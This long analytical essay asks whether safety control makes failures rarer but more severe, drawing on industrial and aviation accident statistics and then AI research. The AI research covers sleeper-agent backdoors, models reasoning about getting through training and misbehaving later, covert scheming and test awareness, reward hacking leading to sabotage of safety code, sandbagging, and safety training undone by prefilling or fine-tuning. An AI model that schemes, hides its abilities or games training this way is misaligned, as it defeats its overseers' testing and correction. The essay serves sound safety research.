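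Barnett and Wang gave no significance test for these correlations. A correlation of −0.34 would need data from about 34 airlines to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the United States had far fewer major airlines than that. Fatal crashes were also too rare to rank the airlines by death risk. On the long-established national carriers, passengers died in only 15 domestic accidents from 1987 to 1996. USAir's death risk in those years was about five times that of the others, but in the previous decade it had been about a fifth of theirs. Barnett and Wang calculated that chance alone would give one airline such a large share of the losses about one time in nine. If the airlines were all equally safe, there were no real differences in death risk for incident rates to predict.

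Barnett and Wang concluded that counts of non-fatal events are a poor measure of the risk of death, although safety staff should still learn from every such event. They did not argue that small accidents make flying safer.

### How reporting can reverse the result

Differences in reporting can make a positive relationship between minor incidents and deaths look negative. Suppose one airline has 100 minor incidents and reports 90, while a careless rival has 200 and reports 60. If the rival also has twice as many deaths, deaths are proportional to incidents, as Heinrich would have expected. In the official record, however, the rival has fewer incidents and more deaths.

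Dekker and Pitzer argue that tight control can discourage reporting, because organisations may give people incentives to hide bad news and show low numbers. This human concealment would support the strong claim if the missing reports would have led somebody to remove a fatal hazard. If nobody would have acted on the reports, their absence makes the statistics misleading but does not make the work more dangerous.

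Their other evidence is suggestive, but they chose it from the literature because it related to their suspicion that safety bureaucracy backfires. They cite the 2010 blowout of BP's Macondo oil well, which killed 11 people after six supposedly injury-free years. But a single case can't show whether clean safety records make disasters more likely.

### The Texas City refinery

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, everyone who died was in or near trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet (37 metres) from a drum that released flammable liquid and vapour straight into the air. The Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists "process safety metrics", meaning measures of how well a plant controls hazards such as fires and explosions, among its key issues.

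Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that BP measured its safety record by injuries to individuals, such as those from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. A refinery can do well on this measure while its protection against explosions gets worse, because explosions are rare and most injuries have other causes. The federal workplace regulator also concentrated on sites with high injury rates, and made only one planned inspection of how BP's Texas City refinery controlled its major hazards, in 1998. Yet the refinery had a history of fatal accidents, so better statistics might have given a warning.

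The board's chair, Merritt, said BP was "fixed on lost-time incident rate and personal-injury rate" as its measure of risk, according to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007). She also agreed that cost-cutting despite repeated warnings summed up the findings. In 2004, executives had challenged the refineries to cut budgets by another 25%. Texas City therefore had too little control over its major hazards. The case would support the strong claim only if preventing slips and falls had diverted money or attention from preventing explosions. It may have diverted attention, but the budget cuts more simply explain the lack of money.

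### Amalberti's argument about very safe systems

The French safety researcher René Amalberti argued in *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001) that methods which make a dangerous system safe can stop working once it is very safe, with about one disaster per ten million operations. The remaining disasters tend to come from unusual combinations of faults, each of which looks harmless in an incident report. Managers who respond to every report with another rule make the system more rigid and complicated without preventing those combinations. Staff who rarely meet small errors may also lose practice, as Bainbridge had warned could happen to plant operators.

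His main evidence was that the safest industries seemed to stop improving at about this level. These industries do have difficulty learning from deaths alone. Elvik, who used Norwegian railways to examine Amalberti's ideas, notes that Norway often has no passenger deaths in aviation, rail or sea travel. Managers then can't use one year's deaths to judge whether a new rule has worked. Some organisations also have more rules than they can use. Dekker and Pitzer report that two years before Macondo, BP warned that it had too many risk processes and that they had become "too complicated and cumbersome to effectively manage".

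Even if progress did stop, that would not establish that more rules do harm, because one would expect a flat accident rate if the new rules were merely useless. Amalberti describes how rules might do harm, by making systems rigid and leaving staff unpractised, but the levelling-off is not evidence that they did.

In 2001 it was reasonable to think that aviation had become as safe as it could be. Barnett and Wang put the risk of death per flight on American domestic jets at 1 in 7 million for 1987–1996, close to Amalberti's threshold. The risk on the long-established national airlines was higher than in the decade before, though chance could explain the increase.

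### The long-run record of aviation

Aviation has become much safer since then. The table gives worldwide figures from the aviation data company behind Cirium's *Flying safer than ever*.

| Period | Passengers carried per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1990s | 1.8 million |
| 2000–2009 | 3.5 million |
| 2010–2019 | 12.9 million |
| 2020–2024 | 27 million |

In the safest group of countries, there was one death per 33.1 million boardings from 2008 to 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020). Deaths per passenger are not quite the same measure as disasters per operation, but this figure is well beyond the level at which Amalberti expected progress to stop. Progress has not slowed, either. Barnett (2015) gave a rule of thumb that the risk of death per flight in rich countries had halved every decade since jets came into use.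 Five years later, he found that the most recent improvement was closer to threefold.

The decline in fatal accidents began much earlier. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) gives 10 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in the 1930s, 1 in the 1950s and 0.1 in the 1970s. Regulators tightened their control of aviation over the same decades. Better engines and aircraft also contributed, so control doesn't explain the whole decline. But if control had made the remaining crashes severe enough to outweigh the drop in their number, deaths per passenger would have risen.

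The industry also found ways to learn from small failures. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially. After several fatal crashes in the mid-1990s, airlines, regulators and pilots' unions set up further voluntary programmes that did not punish people for mistakes they reported, according to a press account quoted by Econlib.

Reports of incidents can rise while safety improves. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents on major American airlines doubled, while passengers' risk of death fell by two thirds. Greater willingness to report incidents could produce these figures, so the correlation alone does not show that more incidents made flying safer.

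### What the correlations can show about the strong claim

Neither Saloniemi and Oksanen nor Barnett and Wang measured how tightly anyone controlled the work. To support the strong claim, researchers would need evidence that control, rather than poor reporting or a different kind of work, explained the low number of small accidents, and a comparison with the same work under looser control. A correlation provides neither. Even a correlation of −0.82 shows only how consistently two rates move in opposite directions, not how many deaths are involved.

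A better study would tighten control at some sites but not at others and compare the number of deaths. If deaths occur independently and the two groups are the same size, the study would have to record about 950 deaths in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase. The mines in Yorio and Moore's sample had 772 deaths in thirteen years. The existing statistics therefore cannot rule out a modest harmful effect of tight control in a particular industry, though they offer little reason to believe in a large one.

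Comparisons between AI developers would have the same reporting problem. A developer that installs a better monitor will record more minor misconduct even if its models behave no worse. If the monitor also helps prevent severe failures, the developer would have more recorded small failures and fewer large ones than a developer that monitors poorly. This negative correlation would result from closer monitoring, so it would not be a reason to loosen control.

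## Experiments on adversarial training and where failures move

Researchers can copy an AI model's weights, train one copy to behave better, and give both copies the same tests. This comes close to running the same mine under both loose and tight control, which nobody can do. Such experiments are the most direct way to find out whether training that suppresses bad behaviour makes severe failures more common, but most of them measure how often a model fails and not how much harm each failure would do.

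### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers developed it largely for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Changes to a picture that are too slight for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier mistake it for something else. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the remedy as a formula:

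minimise over *θ* the average of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, and the average covers all the pictures the classifier might meet. The model's weights are *θ*, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. *S* is the set of changes an attacker may make, such as any change that alters no pixel by more than about 3% of its range, and *δ* is one such change. The inner part of the formula finds the most damaging change in *S*. The outer part finds the weights that do best against it. In practice, training alternates between the two:

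1. Take some training pictures with their correct labels.
2. For each picture, search *S* for the change that raises the loss most. The usual method takes many small steps in whichever direction raises the loss, and returns to the nearest point in *S* whenever a step goes outside it.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed pictures.
4. Repeat with the new weights, because a different change may now be the worst.

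If the loss is close to zero for every change in *S*, no attacker who stays within *S* can fool the model. Mądry and colleagues only partly achieved this. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best models correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of small colour photographs. Even a model with a perfect score could be fooled by changes outside *S*, and the search in the second step may miss the worst change inside *S*.

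### Why protection depends on the set

A small example shows how much depends on *S*. It uses the data model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) extended that model to several kinds of attack.

Suppose a classifier must predict whether the correct answer is +1 or −1. One strong feature of the input equals the correct answer 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Ten thousand weak features are each shifted towards the correct answer by only 0.04 on average, with random variation of about 1. Any one of them is almost useless, but their shifts add up to 400, while the random variation in their sum is only about 100. A classifier that adds them up is therefore correct more than 99.9% of the time.

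One attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.08. Another can make changes totalling 2 and may apply them all to a single feature. The table shows how often two simple classifiers are correct.

| Classifier | No attack | Small shift in every feature | Large change to one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Adds up the weak features | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

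A shift of 0.08 is twice the lean of each weak feature, so it reverses their sum, but it is too small to turn +1 into a negative number. A change of 2 turns +1 into −1 but hardly affects a sum of 400.

For a common type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives high accuracy that collapses under small shifts, while adversarial training against those shifts makes the classifier as accurate as the strong feature alone. In the example, adversarial training cuts the failure rate under small shifts from nearly 100% to 5%, but raises the failure rate under a single large change from almost 0% to 100%. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can do better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over these two attacks.

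If both kinds of failure do equal harm and attackers can use either, the training has only moved the weakness. If the large change leads to worse accidents and attackers switch to it, the training has made failures more severe, as in the strong claim. The formula cannot distinguish these cases because it includes neither which attacks people will use nor how much harm a wrong answer does.

### What robustness cost in practice

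The same example shows how making a classifier robust can lower its ordinary accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time even when nobody attacks it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy on such data can be correct at most 19% of the time under small shifts. They also found that adversarial training reduced the ordinary accuracy of real image classifiers when training images were plentiful, though it sometimes improved accuracy when they were scarce.

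Later work has reduced this loss of accuracy but not eliminated it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones. Where a figure existed for an ordinary model with exactly the same network design, the adversarially trained models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the test. Only two models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

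Robustness has improved since 2017. On the small colour photographs, the best model in Bunzel's comparison is correct 75% of the time under a standard set of attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that people would score about 90%, because roughly one altered picture in ten no longer matches its label. It also concludes that existing methods would not solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

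Protection against one kind of change often fails to carry over to another. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that it sometimes made a model more vulnerable to the other kind. To address this, Tramèr and Boneh put every known attack into *S*, but their models usually made 5–10% more errors than models trained against each attack separately. More recent methods choose among the attacks during training, but *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) still describes trade-offs between kinds of robustness as inherent. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes other methods that aim to protect against unforeseen attacks.

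One of Tramèr and Boneh's results anticipated the later worry about concealment, though their model could not have intended to hide anything. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits against three kinds of change at once, and it seemed to resist them all. But the training had made the loss a poor guide to the model's mistakes, so the usual search no longer found them. Under attacks that didn't rely on this guide, the model was correct only 52% of the time.

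These studies count every misclassified picture equally, so they provide no evidence about severity. They also find that adversarial training reduces errors under attack but increases everyday errors, which doesn't fit the idea that failures become rarer but worse.

### Sleeper agents

Nobody can list every prompt that might cause misconduct in a language model, so developers search for prompts that do and train the model on those. The worry that this training hides misconduct without removing it comes largely from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. Hubinger explained the experiments in episode 39 of Daniel Filan's podcast (2024).

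The team built a model organism, a model in which researchers deliberately plant a fault so they can test remedies. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and fine-tuned it to behave well unless its prompt contained a particular trigger. In one version, the trigger made the model write code with security holes. In a simpler version, it made the model tell users that it hated them.

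Some of the models also learned to write out reasoning about how to get through training and misbehave afterwards. Others learned to behave the same way without writing out the reasoning. The training of a third group involved no such reasoning.

The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, in which the trigger never appeared. The fault survived in the largest models, and deceptive reasoning made it more persistent. Training easily removed the fault from the smallest models, where deceptive reasoning made it even easier to remove.

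The team expected adversarial training to succeed where ordinary training had failed. They used the simpler version to find prompts that produced the hostile message without the real trigger, such as ones telling the model that it was now in real use. They then mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning. At the start, the model gave the hostile message on about 10% of all training prompts, though this figure depends on how many of these prompts the team had added.

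The model learned to answer these prompts properly, but it gave the hostile message 100% of the time when shown the real trigger, both before and after adversarial training. In the formula's terms, the trigger lay outside *S*, and good behaviour inside *S* did not spread to it.

Some of the models wrote out their reasoning, which offers an explanation for why adversarial training failed on them. Early in training, they treated the misleading prompts as opportunities to misbehave. Later, they consistently wrote that the real trigger was missing and concluded that they should still behave well. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) write in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that the training taught models to conceal their deception better. This fits the models that wrote out their reasoning, but Hubinger told Filan that he did not know why adversarial training failed on the others.

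No failure became more severe in this experiment. After the training, the hostile message was as common as before on prompts with the trigger and less common on prompts without it, so the total number of failures fell. But a developer who didn't know the trigger could have found misconduct before the training and might have found none afterwards. This would support the strong claim if finding none led the developer to release a dangerous model it would otherwise have held back. The experiment did not test how developers would respond.

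### Whether a planted fault is a fair test

The main objection is that the researchers planted the fault and supplied the deceptive reasoning. A fault that arises in normal training might be encoded differently in the weights and be easier or harder to remove.

Hubinger largely accepts this. He compares the work to giving mice a disease to test treatments, which sometimes fail to carry over to people. The experiment was meant to show what happens if a model has such a fault, and it gives little evidence of how likely a model is to have one. He does argue that the models deceived clumsily, inventing numbers and making arithmetic mistakes, and that one might expect clumsy deception to be easier to remove. This argument is weak, since a fault may last simply because the researchers trained it in so thoroughly.

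*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* provides some support for that explanation, since longer training to plant the fault generally made it harder to remove. The paper repeats the simpler version of the experiment on two sizes of Llama, a family of models from Meta. The researchers tried to remove the fault by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. The table shows what happened to the hostile message.

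| Llama model | Deceptive reasoning used to prepare the training answers | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion weights | No | Remained | Gone |
| 70 billion weights, different training algorithm | Yes | Remained | Gone |
| 8 billion weights | Yes | Remained | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion weights | No | Remained | Remained |

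These results partly contradict the original study. Deceptive reasoning made the fault less persistent here, and the most persistent fault was in a small model. The researchers also tested three sleeper agents built by others, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the fault from all three with little loss of ability.

The pirate training may not have fully removed the hostile message, which came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that behaviour suppressed by simple fine-tuning often returned after further training.

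Together, these results make it hard to argue that safety training generally fails to remove planted faults. But they do not overturn the most striking finding of *Sleeper Agents*, because the replication tested fine-tuning and not adversarial training.

### Faults that disappear and faults that change

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They planted faults in a small agent so that a trigger made it do something harmful, such as deleting a file or transferring money. They tested a remedy for a developer who knows neither the trigger nor the harmful act. The developer plants a second fault with a known trigger, trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, and hopes the first fault disappears as well.

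Planting a second fault erased about 56% of the original faults in 115 experiments, and training away the second fault then removed almost all the rest. When this training taught the agent to just continue with the user's task, the original fault's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When it taught the agent to acknowledge the known trigger and decline the harmful act, the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 cases.

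Several faults planted together were harder to remove, and planting a new fault on top erased only about 36% of them. But when the researchers knew one of the original triggers and trained that fault away, 52 of the 60 measurements on the other faults also fell below 5%. The researchers still found traces of the original trigger inside one treated model, although it behaved normally. Such traces matter only if something can turn them back into harmful acts.

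As a side effect of the first step, the original trigger survived in about 19% of the experiments but set off the second fault's action instead of its own. For example, a trigger that used to make the model delete a file might make it send one to an outsider. A simple count of failures would miss this change, even though the harm could be greater or smaller. Huang and colleagues did not measure harm, so these cases show that training can change the kind of failure but not that it made failures worse. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the second fault a harmless action.

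### Training against covert action

Two experiments from 2025 are closer to normal development because the researchers did not plant a trigger. In one, Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to reduce scheming. A model schemes when it covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The researchers measured covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information.

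OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of anti-scheming rules before acting. Across a wide range of tests, covert actions fell about thirtyfold in each model, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The speaker in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes this as the easier case because, unlike the models in *Sleeper Agents*, these had not been trained to resist the remedy.

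Rare but serious failures remained, so the weak claim could be true here if the training removed trivial covert actions more thoroughly than serious ones. The overall rates cannot settle this, because they count all covert actions together. At those rates, however, o3's covert actions would fall from 1,300 to 40 in 10,000 tests, so the remaining ones would have to be about 32 times as harmful on average for the total harm to stay the same.

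That calculation assumes that models behave in use as they do in tests. The trained models may have been better at recognising tests, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced scheming, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they thought they were being tested. eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* quotes the researchers as saying that removing scheming and concealing it better "look the same from the outside".

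Suppose, for example, that the untrained model never recognises a test and acts covertly 13% of the time. After training, it recognises nine tests in ten and never acts covertly in those, but does so in 4% of the others. The measured rate is then 0.4%, as it was for o3, but the rate in real use is 4%. Training would have reduced covert actions about threefold in real use, compared with about thirtyfold in tests. Users would still be safer, unless the developer responded to the test result by giving the model much more work, or more dangerous work.

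### Safe in chat but not in agent tasks

The second experiment produced misconduct that nobody had directly trained. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of runs.

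The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, which used prompts resembling chat conversations. The model behaved well in tests that also resembled chat, but some misconduct persisted in agent tasks, which the training had not covered.

The experiment fits the weak claim better than the strong one. It did not show that safety training increased misconduct in agent tasks, as direct support for the strong claim would require. The training removed misconduct in chat, where it was probably less harmful, but left it in agent tasks, where it was probably more harmful because an agent can do damage without a person acting on its answers. A developer who tested the model only in chat would have been falsely reassured. More varied safety training reduced the problem, as did preventing the model from cheating.

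Another remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating on the programming tasks was acceptable. The model still cheated on them more than 99% of the time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75–90%. The likely explanation is that a model learns to misbehave more generally when it is rewarded for cheating against its instructions, but not when it has permission to cheat.

This experiment comes closest to showing that a looser rule can make severe failures rarer. The permissive instructions allowed almost constant minor misconduct but prevented most serious misconduct. Preventing the cheating also worked, however, so the result does not favour looser control in general. The danger came from forbidding, or seeming to forbid, cheating that the training still rewarded.

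## Experiments on capabilities and behaviours that survive suppression

A model that stops misbehaving in tests may have lost the ability to misbehave, or it may still have the ability but not show it. The sleeper-agent experiments gave one example of a fault that survived training. This matters to the strong claim because a behaviour that was merely suppressed can return unexpectedly once the model is in use.

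### Absent, latent and conditional abilities

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives working definitions of exhibiting and possessing a capability. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would bring out such answers. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the capability.

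A latent capability is something a model can still do but normally does not show. This is slightly broader than their definition of possession, because it includes capabilities that only further training brings out. A conditional capability appears only in certain circumstances, such as when a prompt resembles the model's training material. An ordinary test can give the same clean result whether a capability is absent, latent or conditional.

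Researchers tell these cases apart by varying the prompts, measuring the model's internal activity, or training the model a little further. If an ability returns after training that could not have taught it, the model had never lost it.

### Safety training that changes the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without losing much of its ability to answer them. The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token. Training can bring the probability of the whole reply down to zero by changing only the probability of the first token. The model then never starts a harmful reply, but it may well finish one that something else has started.

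"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compared safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models with versions that had no safety training. On harmful replies, the two versions' predictions differed mostly in the first few tokens. Starting the reply with a refusal also had much of the same effect as safety training. The Llama model without safety training responded harmfully to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its reply begin "I apologize, but I cannot".

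Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop a harmful reply once it has begun. People who write example answers don't begin a harmful one and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful reply, so it gets no penalty for what it would have written there.

Shallow changes to a model's behaviour are easy to undo. Six steps of retraining on harmful examples raised the Llama model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. Even training it to summarise conversations raised the rate to 23.4%, though the same training hardly affected Gemma.

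Qi and colleagues added examples to the Llama model's training that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. When they started its replies with five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to give harmful replies 42.1% of the time before the new training and 2.8% after it. Deliberate retraining on harmful data could still undo the improvement.

These models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged training method suppressed unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total as standard training, and that the advantage continued well past the start of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity separates harmful from harmless replies more and more clearly as the reply gets longer, even while the model keeps writing. A monitor could use that signal to stop a reply that shallow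 training had let through.

### How long suppression lasts

He and colleagues tested how durable suppression is in two model organisms, built mainly from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The narrow-trigger organism cheats on multiple-choice questions. If the prompt hints at a wrong option, for example by claiming that a professor chose it, the model gives that option. Without a hint, it answers normally. The broad-trigger organism was trained only to write insecure code, but it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medicines to a bored user.

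The researchers measured how much of the behaviour disappeared at once, how much came back after further training, and how well the model still answered ordinary questions. They compared several methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy good answers.
- Gradient-ascent unlearning runs training in reverse on the bad examples, which makes them less likely, while training normally on clean ones.
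- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model answer each question several times and makes the better answers more likely.
- PEARL, their own method, is a version of GRPO that also gives the model practice at recovering from a reply that has started to go wrong.

PEARL works as follows:

1. Before suppression, collect misbehaving replies from the organism.
2. For each question, have the model write some answers from scratch and continue others from a random point inside one of the bad replies.
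3. Score only the part the model adds. For the cheating organism, the correct option earns +1 and the hinted one −1.
4. Compare answers that had the same starting point, and make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The extra starting points address the gap that Qi and colleagues described. Once a model mostly behaves well, it seldom produces a partly harmful reply during ordinary reinforcement learning, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

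The table shows GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate, which is the share of questions the model answers correctly without a hint but switches to the hinted wrong option when it sees the hint. The organism's rate before suppression was 70.3%. A dash means there is no figure for that combination.

| Method | Just after suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
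|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Fine-tuning on bad openings with good endings | 8.4% | – | 35.4% |
| Gradient-ascent unlearning | 44.7% | – | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Fine-tuning on bad openings with good endings did no better than plain fine-tuning. PEARL's advantage therefore seems to come from having the model practise its own recoveries, and not just from showing it bad openings. PEARL also did not make the model less capable. Planting the fault had cut its accuracy on questions without hints from 57.5% to 45.5%, and after PEARL it was 58.7%.

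Before the researchers planted a fault in GPT-OSS-20B, the model already cheated on 26.1% of these questions. Every method except unlearning brought cheating well below that rate, and after PEARL the rate stayed below 26.1% even when the researchers trained the model to cheat again.

Results on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, were more mixed. Unlearning cut cheating to 0.6%, but the model then answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly. GRPO alone failed, leaving a cheating rate of 74.8%. PEARL cut the rate to 1.6% and supervised fine-tuning to 3.9%. After 500 new examples of cheating, both were at about 7.5%, but after 2,000 examples the fine-tuned model cheated less than the PEARL one. He and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning could directly target such a narrow fault.

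PEARL did best on the broad fault, which has no single trigger to train against. The model organism initially gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 3.8%, GRPO to 3.2% and PEARL to 1.0%. GRPO and PEARL were each preceded by a short round of fine-tuning. After retraining on 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rates rose to 14.8%, 6.3% and 1.7% respectively. Retraining on unrelated reasoning examples did not bring this fault back.

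The method needs bad replies for training, so developers can use it only against misbehaviour they have already found and can score reliably. In these experiments, all the bad replies for each fault came from a single model organism. The researchers had also planted both faults, so the doubt about the sleeper agents applies here too.

### Behaviour that appears only in some circumstances

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but varied the test prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to standard questions fell almost to zero. When they asked for answers in a code-like format, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

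Mixing good and bad examples hid much more of the misalignment. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time in the code-like format.

They also re-examined telling a model during training that its bad behaviour is acceptable, a remedy that had worked well in Anthropic's experiment on cheating. In most of their tests, particular prompts could still bring out misconduct after this training, though usually less often than without the remedy.

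One test had the opposite result, and of these experiments it comes closest to showing a suppressed behaviour returning in a stronger form. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that match Hitler's biography. Without the remedy, the model said it was Hitler in 31% of replies. With the remedy, it hardly ever did so under normal conditions, but it did so nearly 100% of the time when the prompt repeated the permissive instruction from training.

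This is weak evidence for the strong claim. The result varied greatly between training runs, and a differently worded instruction suppressed the persona completely except under nearly identical prompts. The overall rate of harmful answers changed much less. It was 11% without the remedy, 6% with it, and 13% when the instruction reappeared.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge, such as facts that would help somebody build a weapon. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define success strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should look no different from those of a model that had learned and then lost the date 1949. In mathematical terms, the weights after unlearning and the correct answer share no information:

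*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

Here *θ* is the original weights, *U* the unlearning procedure and *Y* the answer.

One test of unlearning divides a set of facts into two groups that give no clues about each other. Researchers make the model unlearn both groups, then retrain it on one and test it on the other. Any facts the model recovers from the second group must have stayed in the weights, because the retraining could not have taught them.

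After retraining on 628 facts, the models regained at least 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts. This held for every unlearning method the researchers tried on knowledge from the models' initial training, as long as the method left other abilities largely intact. Facts the researchers had added by later fine-tuning seemed easier to remove. Tests on planted knowledge may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is, and the same could be true of tests on planted faults.

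*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) shows the same thing with internal measurements. In one experiment, unlearning cut a model's score on the target material from 78.9 to 0 and shifted its internal activity by 31.7 units on the paper's scale. Retraining brought the score back to 78.2 and reduced the shift to 1.0, which is almost the model's original state. Attempts to recover the material by prompting alone failed, so an ordinary user could not reach it, but someone able to retrain the model could.

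Suppressed capabilities can return after very little fine-tuning, even when no one intends to restore them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a case in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous capabilities. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines how harmless training data can accidentally bring back forgotten content.

Newer methods withstand retraining better. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), retraining on 60 examples cut a standard method's effectiveness score to 0.37, while a hardened version still scored 0.64. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a method that leaves markedly less of the unwanted knowledge in a retrained model, but it describes the leading methods as failing to remove knowledge from the weights.

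### Models trained to hide an ability

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by training the models on prompts without the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, including some locked behind a different password. Poor demonstrations worked less well, which could become a serious limitation once models can do things that no person can demonstrate.

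Detecting that a model was hiding a capability was harder than restoring the capability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), testers had to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. They classified one correctly at first, and two once they were allowed to train the models. This was difficult partly because honest models sometimes looked suspicious too. One correct demonstration was enough to restore full performance in every sandbagging model.

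Further training can reveal what a model is able to do, so these results are useful to developers who include it in their safety tests. They also show that suppression is a weaker safeguard once the weights are public, because other people can then train the model too. Real sandbagging might be harder to undo than a password lock, particularly if a model arrives at it through its own reasoning.

### Keeping a capability from forming

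Filtering dangerous material out of a model's initial training data may prevent the related capability from ever developing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text without documents likely to contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed 8–9% of documents. The models learned much less of the target material than models trained on unfiltered text, and did as well on other subjects.

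Filtering was far more durable than unlearning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the best of those later safeguards, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

Filtering doesn't help when the model can get the information from another source. The filtered models could use dangerous knowledge if the prompt supplied it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that search tools can supply it too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that most leading developers already do some basic filtering, but that discarding whole documents can remove useful text.

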